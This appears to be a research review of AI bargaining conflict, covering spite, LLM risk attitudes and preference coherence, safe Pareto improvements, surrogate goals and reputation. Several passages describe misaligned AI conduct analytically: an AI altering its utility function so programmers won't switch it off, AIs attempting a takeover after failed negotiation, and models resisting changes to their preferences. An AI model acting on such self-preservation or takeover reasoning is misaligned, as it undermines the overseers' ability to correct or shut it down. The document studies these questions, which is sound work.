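Clifton's main worry about spite is that training may reward agents for doing better than their opponents. If a developer keeps whichever agent finishes furthest ahead in a two-player game, a unit the opponent loses counts as much as a unit the agent gains, which corresponds to a spite weight of 1. The pressure is weaker in larger groups. If the developer compares each agent with the average of ten others, taking a unit from one opponent lowers that average by only 0.1. A spite weight of 0.1 puts the threshold in the 60/40 game at 0.76, close to the original 0.8.

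An AI that learns from human choices could also copy biases that make people quarrelsome, even if those people would reject the biases on reflection. Clifton suggests removing training environments that reward such preferences, as long as the agents remain competitive without them, and using adversarial training and interpretability tools to look for conflict-prone behaviour.

Developers can adjust risk attitudes more directly by fine-tuning a model. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, fine-tuned the small model Llama 3.1 8B towards two targets, one nearly risk neutral and one more risk averse, and its choices between investment portfolios closely matched each target. But a prompt can also shift risk attitudes. When Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, prompted a small Qwen3 model to feel mild fear, it refused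 every gamble. When prompted to feel anger, it gambled more, even when the gamble was worth less on average than the sure amount. A developer who trains an agent to be cautious in disputes would therefore need to check that a prompt can't undo the training.

### Expected utility and its rivals

The usual argument for modelling advanced agents as expected utility maximisers starts from a theorem that von Neumann and Morgenstern published in the 1940s. It applies to agents whose preferences meet four conditions:

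- *Completeness*: the agent can compare any two options.
- *Transitivity*: if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
- *Continuity*: if B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- *Independence*: mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportions, doesn't change which one it prefers.

Such an agent behaves as if it gave every outcome a number and maximised the average. An agent that violates transitivity can lose money for nothing. If Alice prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, Bob can charge her a small fee to swap C for B, then B for A, then A for C, leaving her with what she started with and less money. Agents with such preferences should do worse in competition, and an agent able to modify itself has a reason to remove them.

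This argument is weaker for bargaining than for most tasks. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström recount Steve Omohundro's claim that almost any agent would benefit from becoming rational, but they make an exception for cases where others treat the agent worse because it is rational. Bob can exploit a purely rational Alice because she gives way once he has locked in 60.

The trading argument also does little to support completeness. Suppose Alice knows all the facts but has no settled preference about whether a fight is as bad as getting 0 or only as bad as getting 30. She should then make the soft demand if *q* is below 0.5 and the hard one if it is above 0.8, but in between neither demand is a mistake. If she declines any trade she can't judge, nobody can lead her through a cycle of trades, so the model can't predict her demand in that range.

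Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory, which describes how people depart from expected utility, measures outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. Suppose Alice regards 60 as her due, and her pain at getting less is the square root of the shortfall. Getting 50, 40 or 0 then feels like −3.16, −4.47 or −7.75. By being hard, she loses 3.27 if Bob is hard and gains 3.16 if he is soft, so her threshold is 0.51. In the table above, the square root made her more cautious because it applied to what she received, not to her shortfall.

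Alice may also be *ambiguity averse*, meaning she prefers known odds to unknown ones. If her best guess is that Bob has a 90% chance of being soft, but she thinks the chance could be as low as 70%, and she judges each demand by its worst case, the hard demand is worth 42 and the soft one 47. She is therefore soft, although she would be hard if she relied only on her best guess. Tak and colleagues found that their Qwen3 model was close to neutral about gambles with stated odds but strongly averse to unknown odds, so its choices in such gambles would be a poor guide to how it bargains.

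For some purposes, a modeller can accept all of this and still use expected utility, which is flexible enough to fit every row of the table. But the theorem can't justify a threshold of 0.8, because it doesn't restrict how bad a fight is or how much Alice minds Bob's success.

### Whether language models have coherent preferences

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues made the best-known case that current models have something like payoffs. They wrote 500 descriptions of possible states of the world and repeatedly asked 23 models which of two they would prefer, presenting each pair in both orders. If a model chose at random, a quarter of all sets of three outcomes would form a cycle, in which it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. In the largest models, fewer than 1% did. As models got larger, the value they placed on a lottery also came closer to the average value of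 its prizes. In open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models chose the outcome with the highest utility, as estimated from their pairwise choices, more than 60% of the time.

The models had to pick one of the two options, even if they had no preference. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) re-examined the finding that models seemed to value lives in some countries above lives in others. Scores were more uniform across countries on a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint, but the hierarchy returned on a four-point scale without one. The hierarchy may still reflect real but slight preferences, since forced choices between equally valued options should average out to indifference once their order is varied. But the experiment makes it doubtful that forced choices show how strong a preference is, and Alice's threshold depends on that strength.

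Buchanan and Foster found a similar split between the order and the strength of preferences in twelve models that chose portfolios without reasoning first. The models always favoured a portfolio that was better on both risk and return, and their rankings contained few cycles. But adding a third portfolio that was plainly worse changed how strongly they preferred one of the original two. On an index where 1 means no such effect, the models scored between 0.12 and 0.92. The effect mostly matters for close decisions, which in the 60/40 game are the ones near the threshold. An agent's choice between demanding 60 and 40 might therefore depend on whether the options also included a demand for 90 that it would never make.

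Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, doubt that a model's choices come from a single ranking plus noise. They asked seven open-weight models to compare jokes, isotopes, city populations and people in moral dilemmas, with 50 items in each task. If a model has one ranking and equal noise on every item, and it picks A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time, it should pick A over C at least 80% of the time. The models broke this rule too often for chance to explain, even when the wording and order stayed fixed. One model would sacrifice an athlete before an executive and an executive before an old woman, but the old woman before the athlete. A mixture of several rankings often predicted the choices better than a single ranking did. For the moral dilemmas, the effective number of rankings was between 1 and almost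 5.

If an agent draws on a different ranking each time, Alice faces a lottery over several Bobs, each with his own threshold. But Mazeika and colleagues' model allows each outcome its own amount of noise, which can break the 80% rule without any cycles, so the test is weaker evidence against their model than it seems. Some models also needed several rankings for city populations, where there is a right answer, so at least some of the extra rankings must reflect confusion about facts rather than competing values.

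Newer models look more like expected value maximisers. In one test by Mikaelson and colleagues, a model chose between a sure amount and an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing. GPT-4.1 valued the gamble at 7.57 tokens and GPT-5.6 at 9.49, which counts as risk neutral on the test's scale of whole tokens. Mikaelson and colleagues suspect that newer models calculate the gamble's average payoff, which would also explain why rewording the question hardly affects them. Claude Opus 5 was an exception, as its answers varied much more than those of three other recent models, although Mikaelson and colleagues describe it in the text as more stable.

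Even the models that calculate a gamble's average value become cautious when more is at stake. Mikaelson and colleagues offered models gambles that paid either half or one and a half times their average value, with equal probability. The table gives the share of that average each model would give up for a guaranteed payment.

| Model | At $10 | At $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | about 0% | about 8% |
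| Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash | about 5% | about 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | about 10% | about 24% |

An agent with square-root utility would give up 6.7%, so GPT-5.6 Sol at $10 million is slightly more cautious than the square-root agent in the earlier table. If GPT-5.6 Sol's utility is a power of the amount, its threshold in the 60/40 game would be about 0.92. An agent with logarithmic utility would give up 13.4% and would never accept any risk of ending up with nothing. The other three models give up more than that at $10 million, which suggests they would always be soft in a very large dispute. That is a long extrapolation, because none of these gambles involved an opponent or could leave the model with nothing.

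Sometimes a model doesn't seem to value the quantity a scenario uses as its payoff. In one scenario, an AI could make a guaranteed number of every 100 decisions without human review, or accept an even chance of 80 or 10. Opus 5 took a guaranteed 14 and explained that it didn't consider its own autonomy something to maximise. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, offered a guaranteed 34, calculated that the gamble averaged 45 and took it. A model's stated reasons may not be its real ones, but if Opus 5's are, it would be wrong to call it risk averse, because the number of decisions wasn't its payoff.

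Coherent rankings may also fail to motivate behaviour. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted a ranking of outcomes for each of seven models, and these rankings predicted 94% of choices held back for testing. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. They told each model that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its work won, and varied whether the model ranked that outcome high or low. Judges who didn't know which was which preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, close to chance. When the models were simply urged to try hard, judges preferred the resulting work 76.8% of the time. This is strong evidence against using such rankings to predict effort, but weaker evidence about bargaining, where an agent chooses between outcomes more directly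 and doesn't have to work harder to get the one it wants.

An agent that bargains for a person needs to know that person's payoffs. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models' estimates of what someone would pay for each of two items agree with their estimates of the payment that would make the person indifferent to swapping them. It concludes that no single utility function could faithfully summarise such judgments. An agent could therefore negotiate flawlessly using payoffs that don't represent anyone's preferences.

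### What concessions reveal about payoffs

If an agent's payoffs guide its bargaining, its demands should change when its alternative to a deal changes. In the 60/40 game, raising the value of conflict from 0 to 30 lowers the threshold from 0.8 to 0.5. *LLM Rationalis?* found that language models ignored their leverage. It fitted a curve to each sequence of offers to measure how suddenly and how rigidly a negotiator conceded. The models bargained in plain numbers and in ordinary language, with and without details about the market, and the more capable models did not negotiate better.

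An agent that ignores leverage doesn't behave as if it maximises the payoffs the researchers assigned. It may have different payoffs, such as a strong dislike of conceding, or follow a habit that no payoffs describe. Researchers can't tell which from concessions alone, because an agent could also make a hard demand if it were optimistic that the other side would yield. To separate these explanations, an experimenter would have to tell the agent how likely the other side is to yield and vary what a failed deal is worth. The AI models date from 2025 or earlier, and later ones may be less rigid.

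### Payoffs that agents choose

Alice might also change what she values. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, argue that an AI may have good reason to do this if it cares how others treat it and they can at least partly observe its utility function. The AI must judge the change worthwhile by its current utility function. It can do so even if it could behave the same way without the change, because others may respond to the function itself. In Omohundro's example, an agent deters attacks by adding a desire for revenge, even when revenge would set back its other goals. In the paper's opening story, an AI that cares only about paperclips gives weight to its programmers' wishes so that they won't switch it off, and later makes giving in to blackmail enormously painful for itself.

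Suppose Alice raises her spite weight above two-thirds and Bob sees her do it. He knows that she will be hard, so he takes 40 and she gets 60. By her original standards, she has gained 12 compared with the mixed equilibrium. But Bob can do the same. If each must decide before seeing what the other has done, and *p* is the chance that Bob keeps his ordinary payoffs, Alice's options are worth

- change: 60*p*
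- stay as she is: 48*p* + 40(1 − *p*) = 40 + 8*p*

and she should change if *p* is above 0.77. If both change, they fight. The agents are playing Chicken again, with utility functions in place of demands.

A model can still cover this if it treats the change as a first move and holds some things fixed: the original utility functions, the resource and what a fight does to it, and the changes that each agent can make and the other can see. Surrogate goals can be modelled in the same way, though their purpose is to limit damage. The original functions are also needed to judge the result. If both agents raise their spite weight to 1, a fight is no worse for either than an even split under their new payoffs, but under their original payoffs it leaves each 50 units worse off.

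Changing an agent's payoffs binds it less tightly than committing it to an action. Suppose Alice sets her spite weight at 0.7, and it then turns out that a fight would give her −50 and Bob 0. Giving way to a hard Bob is worth 40 − 42 = −2 to her and fighting −50, so she gives way, just as she would if she had posted too small a deposit. Her spite would also affect her other dealings, where she might lose more than she gained from Bob.

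Keeping the original functions fixed works less well if agents change themselves repeatedly, because each agent judges its next change by its new function. Miller and colleagues describe an extreme case in which many equally powerful AIs compete so fiercely that falling slightly behind is fatal. Each gives up a little of its original goal for a function that influences the others better, until they all value nearly the same things. A modeller would then learn little from their original goals and would have to ask which utility functions survive the competition. The argument is informal, and agents also have a reason to resist such changes, since an AI that wants paperclips will usually expect fewer of them if it stops wanting them. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models were more opposed to futures in which their preferences had reversed, but they didn't offer the models anything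 in return for changing.

Other agents also have to believe the change is real. The AI in the opening story worries that its earlier self secretly installed a mechanism to restore its old goals, and uses a lot of computation searching for one. If an agent can't be sure of its own future payoffs, Bob has even less reason to be sure of Alice's.

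## The assumed default behind safe Pareto improvements

Alice and Bob can disagree about who would give way and still both want a fight to do less damage. Earlier they turned down a coin toss between the two 60/40 splits because each expected to get 60 by standing firm. Suppose they are instead offered a deal in which they bargain exactly as they would have anyway, but get 30 each rather than nothing if both demand 60. The deal only matters if both stand firm, so an agent who is right to expect 60 loses nothing by accepting, and one who is wrong gets 30 instead of 0.

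This deal is a safe Pareto improvement (SPI). The Center on Long-Term Risk describes the idea as making conflict less harmful while committing to bargain as if it were just as harmful as before. SPIs are attractive because they seem to need fewer assumptions than other remedies. Alice and Bob don't have to agree on what is fair or on what would happen without the deal, but they do have to bargain as they would have without it. Nobody can observe that hypothetical negotiation, and much of the disagreement about SPIs is over whether it can serve as the standard.

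### Surrogate goals and instructed representatives

Suppose Alice threatens to wreck Bob's data centre unless he hands over 30 units. She would lose 5 by carrying out the threat and he would lose 50, and he gives in 80% of the time. The threat is worth 0.8 × 30 − 0.2 × 5 = 23 to her. Bob now builds a successor with a surrogate goal, which makes it as averse to the deletion of a worthless file as to the loss of the data centre. Alice would lose 4 by deleting the file. If the successor gives in to threats against the file just as often, threatening the file is worth 23.2 to her, so she does that instead. Bob still hands over 30 units 80% of the time, but when he refuses, he loses only the file.

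If the successor gave in only half the time because the file doesn't really matter, the new threat would be worth 13 to Alice, and she would go back to threatening the data centre. So the target must be as likely to concede to a surrogate threat as to an equally credible threat against its original goal, which the Center on Long-Term Risk calls *concession equivalence*. An agent can adopt this as a bargaining policy without changing its values more broadly.

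Oesterheld and Conitzer gave the first formal model of SPIs in 2022, in which representatives play on behalf of others. In a version for Alice and Bob, the representatives can come armed or unarmed. If both are armed, they play the ordinary 60/40 game. If only one is armed, the armed side gets 90 and the other gets −10. If both are unarmed, the payoffs are those of the 60/40 game, except that a clash leaves each with 30. Coming unarmed is *strictly dominated*, which means that another action, here coming armed and making the soft demand, pays more whatever the other side does. By default, then, both representatives come armed.

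Alice and Bob can jointly instruct their representatives to come unarmed but to act as though a clash would leave them with nothing. The representatives then face the same payoffs as in the default game. If they also play as they would in that game, no outcome is worse for Alice or Bob, and a clash leaves each of them 30 better off. According to Sauerberg and Oesterheld's summary of the 2022 result, such an SPI exists whenever the full game contains a smaller game with the same structure as the default one, where each outcome is at least as good for every player as the corresponding default outcome and at least one is better for someone.

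### Programs that renegotiate

DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, build the deal into programs that read each other. A *renegotiation program* contains a default program, which is whatever its owner would otherwise have submitted. It then works as follows:

1. It checks whether the other program also renegotiates. If not, it runs its default.
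2. If the other program does renegotiate, it works out what the two defaults would do against each other.
3. If both programs propose the same improvement on that outcome, they carry it out. Otherwise they act as the defaults would have done.

If Alice and Bob both have "always demand 60" as their default and both propose 30 each after a clash, they get 30 each. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives another example, in which two AIs negotiate over the values of a successor. One demands a 50% share, and the other demands 80% and will trigger a doomsday device if refused. With renegotiation, they make the same demands and the talks still fail, but both then attempt a takeover without the device. Agents could also agree to accept the result of a simulated war.

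### Token games and Chicken with Concede

Representatives and programs require outsiders to verify instructions or code. Sauerberg and Oesterheld's earlier paper, *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, introduced *token games*, which need only *ex post verifiable* commitments, meaning promises whose breach would be visible in the players' actions. In a token game, each player writes a move on a piece of paper, and they reveal the papers at the same time. The players have promised that their actions in the real game will depend on these moves, which have no meaning in themselves.

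In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld let the players promise payments as well. Their first example is a version of Chicken in which Player 2 has a third action, Concede, which gives Player 1 a payoff of 8 and Player 2 a payoff of 0, whatever Player 1 does. Player 2 always gets more by swerving, so Concede is strictly dominated and neither player expects it to be played. But it produces a larger total payoff than any other outcome, and the players can use this surplus.

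| Moves | Original payoffs | Token game payoffs | How the players produce them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 | They toss a weighted coin, crash with probability 5/12 and otherwise both swerve |
| Only Player 1 dares | 5, 1 | 5, 3 | Player 2 concedes and Player 1 pays 3 |
| Only Player 2 dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 | Player 2 concedes and Player 1 pays 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | Player 2 concedes and Player 1 pays 4 |

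Each token payoff is half the original payoff plus 2.5, so in both games a player should dare only if they are more than five-sixths sure that the other will swerve. Neither player is worse off in any row, and a player who is confident of being the only one to dare still expects to get 5. But to keep the incentives the same, two players who both choose "dare" must still crash five times in twelve, even though they could easily avoid it.

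The 60/40 game has no token game of this kind. The players in a token game act on their real payoffs, so the new game must preserve their incentives, which means each player's new payoffs must be a fixed multiple of the old ones plus a constant. The three peaceful outcomes already use all 100 units, so any gain for Alice in one of them would be a loss for Bob. Her payoffs of 60, 50 and 40 therefore can't change. If multiplying by a fixed number and adding a constant leaves two different payoffs unchanged, it leaves every payoff unchanged, including the 0 for a clash. Representatives avoid this problem because they act on the payoffs their instructions assign them.

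Sauerberg and Oesterheld get around this by bringing in an outside bettor. Alice and Bob promise that if their tokens clash, they will hand all 100 units to whoever holds a certain security instead of fighting. This leaves them with nothing, as a fight would have done. Then they sell the security. A buyer who puts the chance of a clash at 4% would pay up to 4 units for it. If Alice and Bob split the 4 units equally, each expects 50 instead of the 48 they get in the mixed equilibrium.

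The sale must not affect how the players play. They cannot make other commitments before it, or they would have a reason to raise the price by making a clash more likely. They also should not see the price until they have played. If Alice learned that someone had paid 90, she would conclude that the buyer expected a clash, and she would make the soft demand.

### How often such agreements exist

Sauerberg and Oesterheld also generated 350,000 random two-player games, 50,000 for each number of actions per player from three to nine, with every payoff drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. They counted how many games had an SPI of each type.

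| Type of agreement | Without payments | With payments |
|---|---|---|
| A single agreed outcome | 7.5% | 10.1% |
| Representatives with assigned payoffs | 6.4% | 12.1% |
| Token game | 9.0% | 46.3% |

Letting players destroy some of their own payoff raises the figure for token games without payments from 9.0% to 10.6%. This can help because keeping the incentives the same sometimes requires a deliberate loss.

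The 46.3% is much less encouraging for bargaining than it looks. In 71% of the games where token games with payments offer an SPI, only one player can gain from it. Random payoffs also avoid the obstacle in the 60/40 game, because two outcomes in a random game almost never have the same total, whereas all peaceful splits of a fixed resource do. The experiment compares the methods fairly on random games, but it can't show how often two AI agents disputing computing capacity would find an SPI.

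### Dropped actions and games of the same form

*Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) states two assumptions that token games and representatives rely on. The first is that players play as if strictly dominated actions didn't exist. The second is that they play *isomorphic* games the same way. Games are isomorphic if they differ only in the names of the actions and in the scale and zero point of each player's payoffs.

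Neither assumption requires predicting which equilibrium the players will reach, a problem Oesterheld and Conitzer consider unsolved and probably unsolvable. Instead, one can chain the assumptions. If players treat game A like game B and game B like game C, then we can infer what they would do in C from what they would do in A, and C is an SPI on A if every outcome in C is better than the matching outcome in A. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that, for assumptions like these two, chaining simple steps in this way finds every SPI that follows from them.

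The first assumption is critical in Chicken with Concede. If Player 2 would sometimes concede by default, Player 1 would sometimes get 8, but the token game never gives Player 1 more than 5. Even a small chance of Concede therefore makes the agreement unsafe for Player 1, though it may still be worth accepting. The experiment with random games depends on the same assumption. When players also drop actions that are dominated by a random mixture of other actions, the share of games with an SPI rises by 11% to 54%, depending on the method.

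The second assumption is reasonable for ideal players, because multiplying all payoffs by the same number doesn't change what they should do. Real agents may behave differently. The language models that Mikaelson and colleagues tested became more cautious as the sums of money grew, so they might play a game for $10 differently from one for $10 million. A modeller could reply that the payoffs should measure utility instead of dollars, but the players would then have to know each other's utilities to design the token game.

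### Whether demands stay the same

The third assumption is that agents don't demand more because an SPI exists. In the original mixed equilibrium, Alice and Bob together lose an average of 4 units to clashes. An SPI that leaves each with 30 after a clash reduces their combined loss per clash from 100 to 40, so if their demands stay the same, the average loss falls to 1.6.

Now suppose they respond to the new payoffs. As in the earlier example where conflict left each side 30, the threshold for the hard demand falls to 0.5 and the chance of a clash in the mixed equilibrium rises to 25%. The average loss is then 10, and each agent expects 45, 3 less than before the SPI.

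| Payoff to each agent from a clash | Joint loss if demands stay the same | Chance of a clash if demands adjust | Joint loss if demands adjust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4% | 4 |
| 30 | 1.6 | 25% | 10 |
| 40 | 0.8 | 100% | 20 |

The last two columns describe the equilibrium in which Alice and Bob behave alike. If each gets *c* from a clash, with *c* no higher than 40, their joint loss in this equilibrium is 200/(50 − *c*). This loss rises as *c* improves, while the loss with unchanged demands falls. When *c* is 30, the SPI reduces the average loss as long as the chance of a clash stays below 10%.

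Even without the equilibrium assumption, an SPI can leave both players worse off. Suppose Alice and Bob are each 70% sure that the other will make the soft demand. Without the SPI, both make the soft demand and get 50 each. With the SPI, each expects 51 from the hard demand and 47 from the soft one, so both make the hard demand and get 30 each. If each is instead 90% sure, both make the hard demand with or without the SPI, and the SPI raises their payoffs from 0 to 30 each.

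Vojtech Kovarik's main objection to SPIs is that their usual framing is unrealistic, because it requires the representatives, and the people who choose them, to act as if nobody had ever thought of SPIs. Once clashes are mild, a developer has a reason to release more aggressive agents, and may come to favour them without intending to or noticing. Suppose that 80% of the agents in a population are soft and that each agent gets 30 from a clash. Hard agents then average 54 and soft ones 48. If developers copy whichever type does best, hard agents will spread until they make up half the population, which brings the joint loss to 10.

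Caspar Oesterheld agrees that demands must stay the same but disagrees that this is usually unrealistic. The Center on Long-Term Risk quotes his example of the problem, in which someone plans to give an AI surrogate goals in 20 years and makes many decisions differently until then because of the plan. But an agent that modifies itself immediately will make all its later decisions with the new goals, and some disputes are isolated enough that nobody prepares for them. Oesterheld also suggests that two people, one of them called Alice, could send lawyers to negotiate and pay them according to the assigned payoffs. Alice could beg her lawyer never to give in, but the lawyer would earn more by ignoring her. Oesterheld acknowledges that she might still hire a more aggressive lawyer to begin with.

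The reply shows that demands can stay the same, but the objection shows that this isn't automatic. Kovarik's case seems closer to AI systems that developers retrain and replace many times before a serious dispute, while Oesterheld's seems closer to a single agent that adopts a surrogate goal before it has thought about what to demand.

### What agents could require of each other

An agent that worries about rising demands can refuse to take part in an SPI unless the other agent meets some condition. The Center on Long-Term Risk has two candidate conditions. Under *participation independence*, an agent makes the same demands as it would have if the other agent hadn't taken part in the SPI. Under *foreknowledge independence*, an agent makes the same demands as it would have if it had known, before choosing them, that the other agent wouldn't take part.

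The Alice who is 70% sure that Bob will be soft expects the SPI to make any clash less harmful, so she commits to demanding 60 from everyone. Bob faces the same demand whether or not he joins the SPI, so she satisfies participation independence. But if she had known that he would refuse, she would have made the soft demand, which was worth 47 to her, compared with 42 for the hard one. This violates foreknowledge independence. If Bob refuses and also demands 60, they have a real fight that they would have avoided without SPIs.

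The argument for participation independence is that when Alice satisfies it, joining doesn't leave Bob in a worse bargaining position than refusing would. The Center is less sure of the argument for foreknowledge independence, though some researchers consider it important. Foreknowledge independence most clearly benefits people outside the bargain. If a developer gives an AI an SPI but keeps its demands the same as they would be without one, the SPI can't make conflict more likely with agents who won't use SPIs. The example suggests that this benefit is large, since participation independence alone permits both the rise from 4% to 25% and the loss of 10.

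### Why agents would choose an SPI

Even with unchanged demands, comparing an SPI with the default may be the wrong comparison. Oesterheld calls this a gap in the justification for surrogate goals and SPIs. In the 2022 model, the players are better off with the SPI than if their representatives had played the true game, however the representatives would have played it. But the players could have given entirely different instructions, which may be better than the SPI.

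Suppose Alice expects the representatives to play the mixed equilibrium. The default, telling her representative to play the true game, is then worth 48 to her, and the SPI is worth 49.2. But she might also be able to tell her representative to always demand 60. If she thinks Bob's representative would then give way 90% of the time, that option is worth 54. The SPI improves on the default, but that gives her no reason to prefer it to this third option.

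The Center on Long-Term Risk describes two possible answers. One is to find a change that improves every strategy the agents might have chosen, so that it doesn't matter which one is the default. Renegotiation aims to do this. For example, Alice can put "always demand 60" inside a renegotiation program, which raises her expected payoff from 54 to 57 if Bob renegotiates too. The other, which Oesterheld calls decision factorization, is for the agent to adopt the surrogate goal first and only then decide whether to make any other commitments.

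Renegotiation improves the outcome once both agents use it, but Alice has to decide whether to use it before she knows what Bob will do. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore assume that agents don't expect to be punished for using it: if two programs fail to renegotiate, Alice expects Bob's program to treat hers as it would have treated her default. The case for this is that if her program treats Bob the same way her default would, he has no reason to treat it differently. Under this assumption, they prove that agents who maximise expected payoff always expect to do at least as well with some renegotiation program as without one, whether or not their beliefs are accurate.

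A small chance of punishment can reverse this. Suppose Alice plans to demand 60, and there is a 10% chance that Bob will do the same and would accept 30 each after a clash. Renegotiation then raises her expected payoff by 3. But Bob might instead refuse to renegotiate, and demand 60 from agents who use the renegotiation program while accepting 40 from those who don't. Against that Bob, using the program reduces Alice's payoff from 60 to 0. She should use it only if she thinks the chance of meeting him is below 5%.

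The Center thinks agents might behave like this if they set their demands using crude information, such as whether the other agent uses SPIs. They might ignore finer details because they fear that others will exploit them for responding to those details, as Bob feared when Alice's program could tell that he had looked. If Alice offers a better fallback only to agents who don't raise their demands against SPI users, Bob loses that fallback if he raises his. This protects her if Bob wants the fallback, but not if he has already decided to opt out.

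### Which SPI to choose

There are usually many SPIs, and the agents may prefer different ones. After a clash, Alice might propose 50 for herself and 40 for Bob, while he proposes the reverse. If their programs require identical proposals, they get nothing. Oesterheld and Conitzer called this the *SPI selection problem* in 2022.

DiGiovanni and colleagues solve part of this problem by letting each program announce a set of acceptable outcomes. If the sets overlap, the programs use a fixed rule to choose an efficient outcome from the overlap. Each set can depend on the other program, so Alice can accept a modest outcome when Bob is stubborn without ending up with the same outcome when he is generous.

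They then ask how much each agent can safely accept. Their answer is the *Pareto meet minimum*, which gives each player the lowest payoff that player gets in any efficient outcome. In the 60/40 game, it is 40 for each. Alice can let Bob have 40 after a clash without weakening her position, because he could have had 40 by giving way to her, and Bob can let her have 40 for the same reason. Under a stronger version of the no-punishment assumption, DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that agents are always willing to renegotiate at least this far. They also show that agents may have no incentive to go further.

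For two agents who were going to clash anyway, this is a large improvement, from nothing to 40 each. But Bob no longer loses anything by making the hard demand. He gets 40 against a hard Alice whether he gives way or not, and he gets 60 instead of 50 if she is soft. If agents choose their defaults with this in mind, both will be hard, and they will lose 20 between them every time, as in the last row of the table. The theorem sets a floor under each agent's payoff, but it doesn't show that agents lose less on average than they would if SPIs didn't exist. That would require something like foreknowledge independence.

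Sauerberg and Oesterheld measured how hard the selection problem is in their random games. With token games and payments, both players could gain but preferred different SPIs in 8% of all games. In those games, a player got on average only 9% of their best possible gain under the other's favourite SPI. With representatives and no payments, such disagreements arose in only 0.2% of games, and the average was 46%. Payments create many more SPIs, but they also create more disagreement over which one to choose. These figures assume that the players know what each SPI is worth to the other, which in practice depends on private beliefs about how the game would go.

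### What remains unsettled

The Center on Long-Term Risk lists the no-punishment assumption among those it wants to relax or understand better. It also thinks one of the algorithms in DiGiovanni and colleagues' paper needs reworking, because the algorithm offers a fallback even to agents who renegotiate more aggressively in response. It is also unclear whether the results hold when agents don't commit simultaneously. Unpublished work at the Center suggests that the core argument still holds, but the researchers haven't checked this precisely, and an agent who commits first may be able to influence what the other chooses.

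The Center also questions the assumption that agents can verify how each other's programs would have responded to different programs. Bob needs to verify this to know that Alice would have demanded just as much if he had refused the SPI. Surrogate goals might avoid this requirement, because Bob may only have to verify that Alice has changed her goals and handed all her decisions to the changed agent. But surrogate goals arguably work only if an agent adopts them before making any other bargaining commitment. If that is right, and Alice locks in a demand for 60 today and plans to add a surrogate goal later, Bob may no longer have any reason to threaten the surrogate.

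## Two agents, one encounter, no developers

Like most other modellers, DiGiovanni leaves out reputation, further agents and developers' decisions. But when Alice commits to a demand, she may also be thinking about next year's dispute with Bob, or about Carol, a third agent who is watching. Her developer may have decided how she bargains long before she met either of them. Leaving out these factors can make conflict look too rare or too common, depending on the case.

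### Meeting again

Suppose Alice and Bob play the 60/40 game repeatedly. Both could be soft every time, on the understanding that if either makes a hard demand, the other will be hard in every later meeting. An agent that breaks this understanding gains 10 once and loses 10 in each later meeting, so neither should break it if they expect at least one more meeting. In a single game, both being soft isn't an equilibrium, so a model that leaves out repetition can make conflict look harder to avoid than it is.

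Repetition can also give an agent a reason to fight. Torges (2021), in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, points out that players may forgo agreement in one round to get better terms later. If Alice has always had the 60, Bob can refuse to give way. He loses 40 in that meeting, but if Alice then yields for good, he gains an extra 20 in each later one. If he is sure this will work, he expects to gain overall from refusing as long as he expects more than two further meetings.

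*Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining* (Pei 2025) studies bargaining in which each deal sets a precedent. In every period, two players divide a surplus, and each can stay flexible or give up a small amount of payoff to commit to a demand. Incompatible commitments destroy that period's surplus, and if both players are flexible, they repeat the last split. When past deals don't affect the status quo, players never commit to anything less than the whole surplus. When past deals do affect it, there are equilibria in which patient players commit to half in almost every period, because a player who stayed flexible would risk the other taking everything and making that the new status quo. Pei proves only that such equilibria exist, and the same game also has wasteful ones.

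### A name for stubbornness

In *Bargaining and Reputation*, Abreu and Gul (2000) add to a standard bargaining model a chance that each player is obstinate and will never lower its demand. Rational players then have a reason to pretend to be obstinate. Levin (2006) sets out a simplified version in lecture notes with the same title.

Suppose Alice and Bob have both demanded 60, whoever gives way gets 40, and each day of delay reduces the value of a settlement by 1%. Each has a 5% chance of being obstinate. Alice loses 0.4 by waiting a day and gains 20 if Bob gives way first, so she is willing to wait if there is a 2% chance that he will give way that day. In equilibrium, each gives way at this rate. The probability that Bob is obstinate rises as he holds out, from 5% at the start to 22% after 75 days and 100% after 150, by which time any rational player has given way. If both are obstinate,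 which happens 0.25% of the time, they never settle.

A rational Alice can do no better than give way on the first day, so she expects only 40. A rational Bob expects the same. Together they lose 20 units, mostly through delay. But if Alice's chance of being obstinate were 10% instead of 5%, Bob would give way immediately half the time. She would then expect 50, while he would still expect 40. Each agent therefore has a reason to build a reputation for stubbornness, although both are worse off than if they had split the resource.

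The size of the loss depends on what obstinate agents might demand. If they all demand 60, two equally matched rational agents lose 20 however rare obstinate agents are. In Abreu and Gul's model, which allows for many kinds of obstinate agent, the delay disappears as such agents become rare, and equally patient players get half each. A modeller who includes only one kind of obstinate agent has therefore assumed much of the conflict that the model predicts.

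Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2015) tested the theory in the laboratory and found that people do imitate obstinate types. *Reputational Spillovers* (Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser, 2026) reports that these subjects also made more aggressive demands and had longer conflicts than the theory predicts. AI agents might be able to avoid such delays, because if Bob can read Alice's program, he can see on the first day whether she will ever give way.

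### When a dispute is effectively a single game

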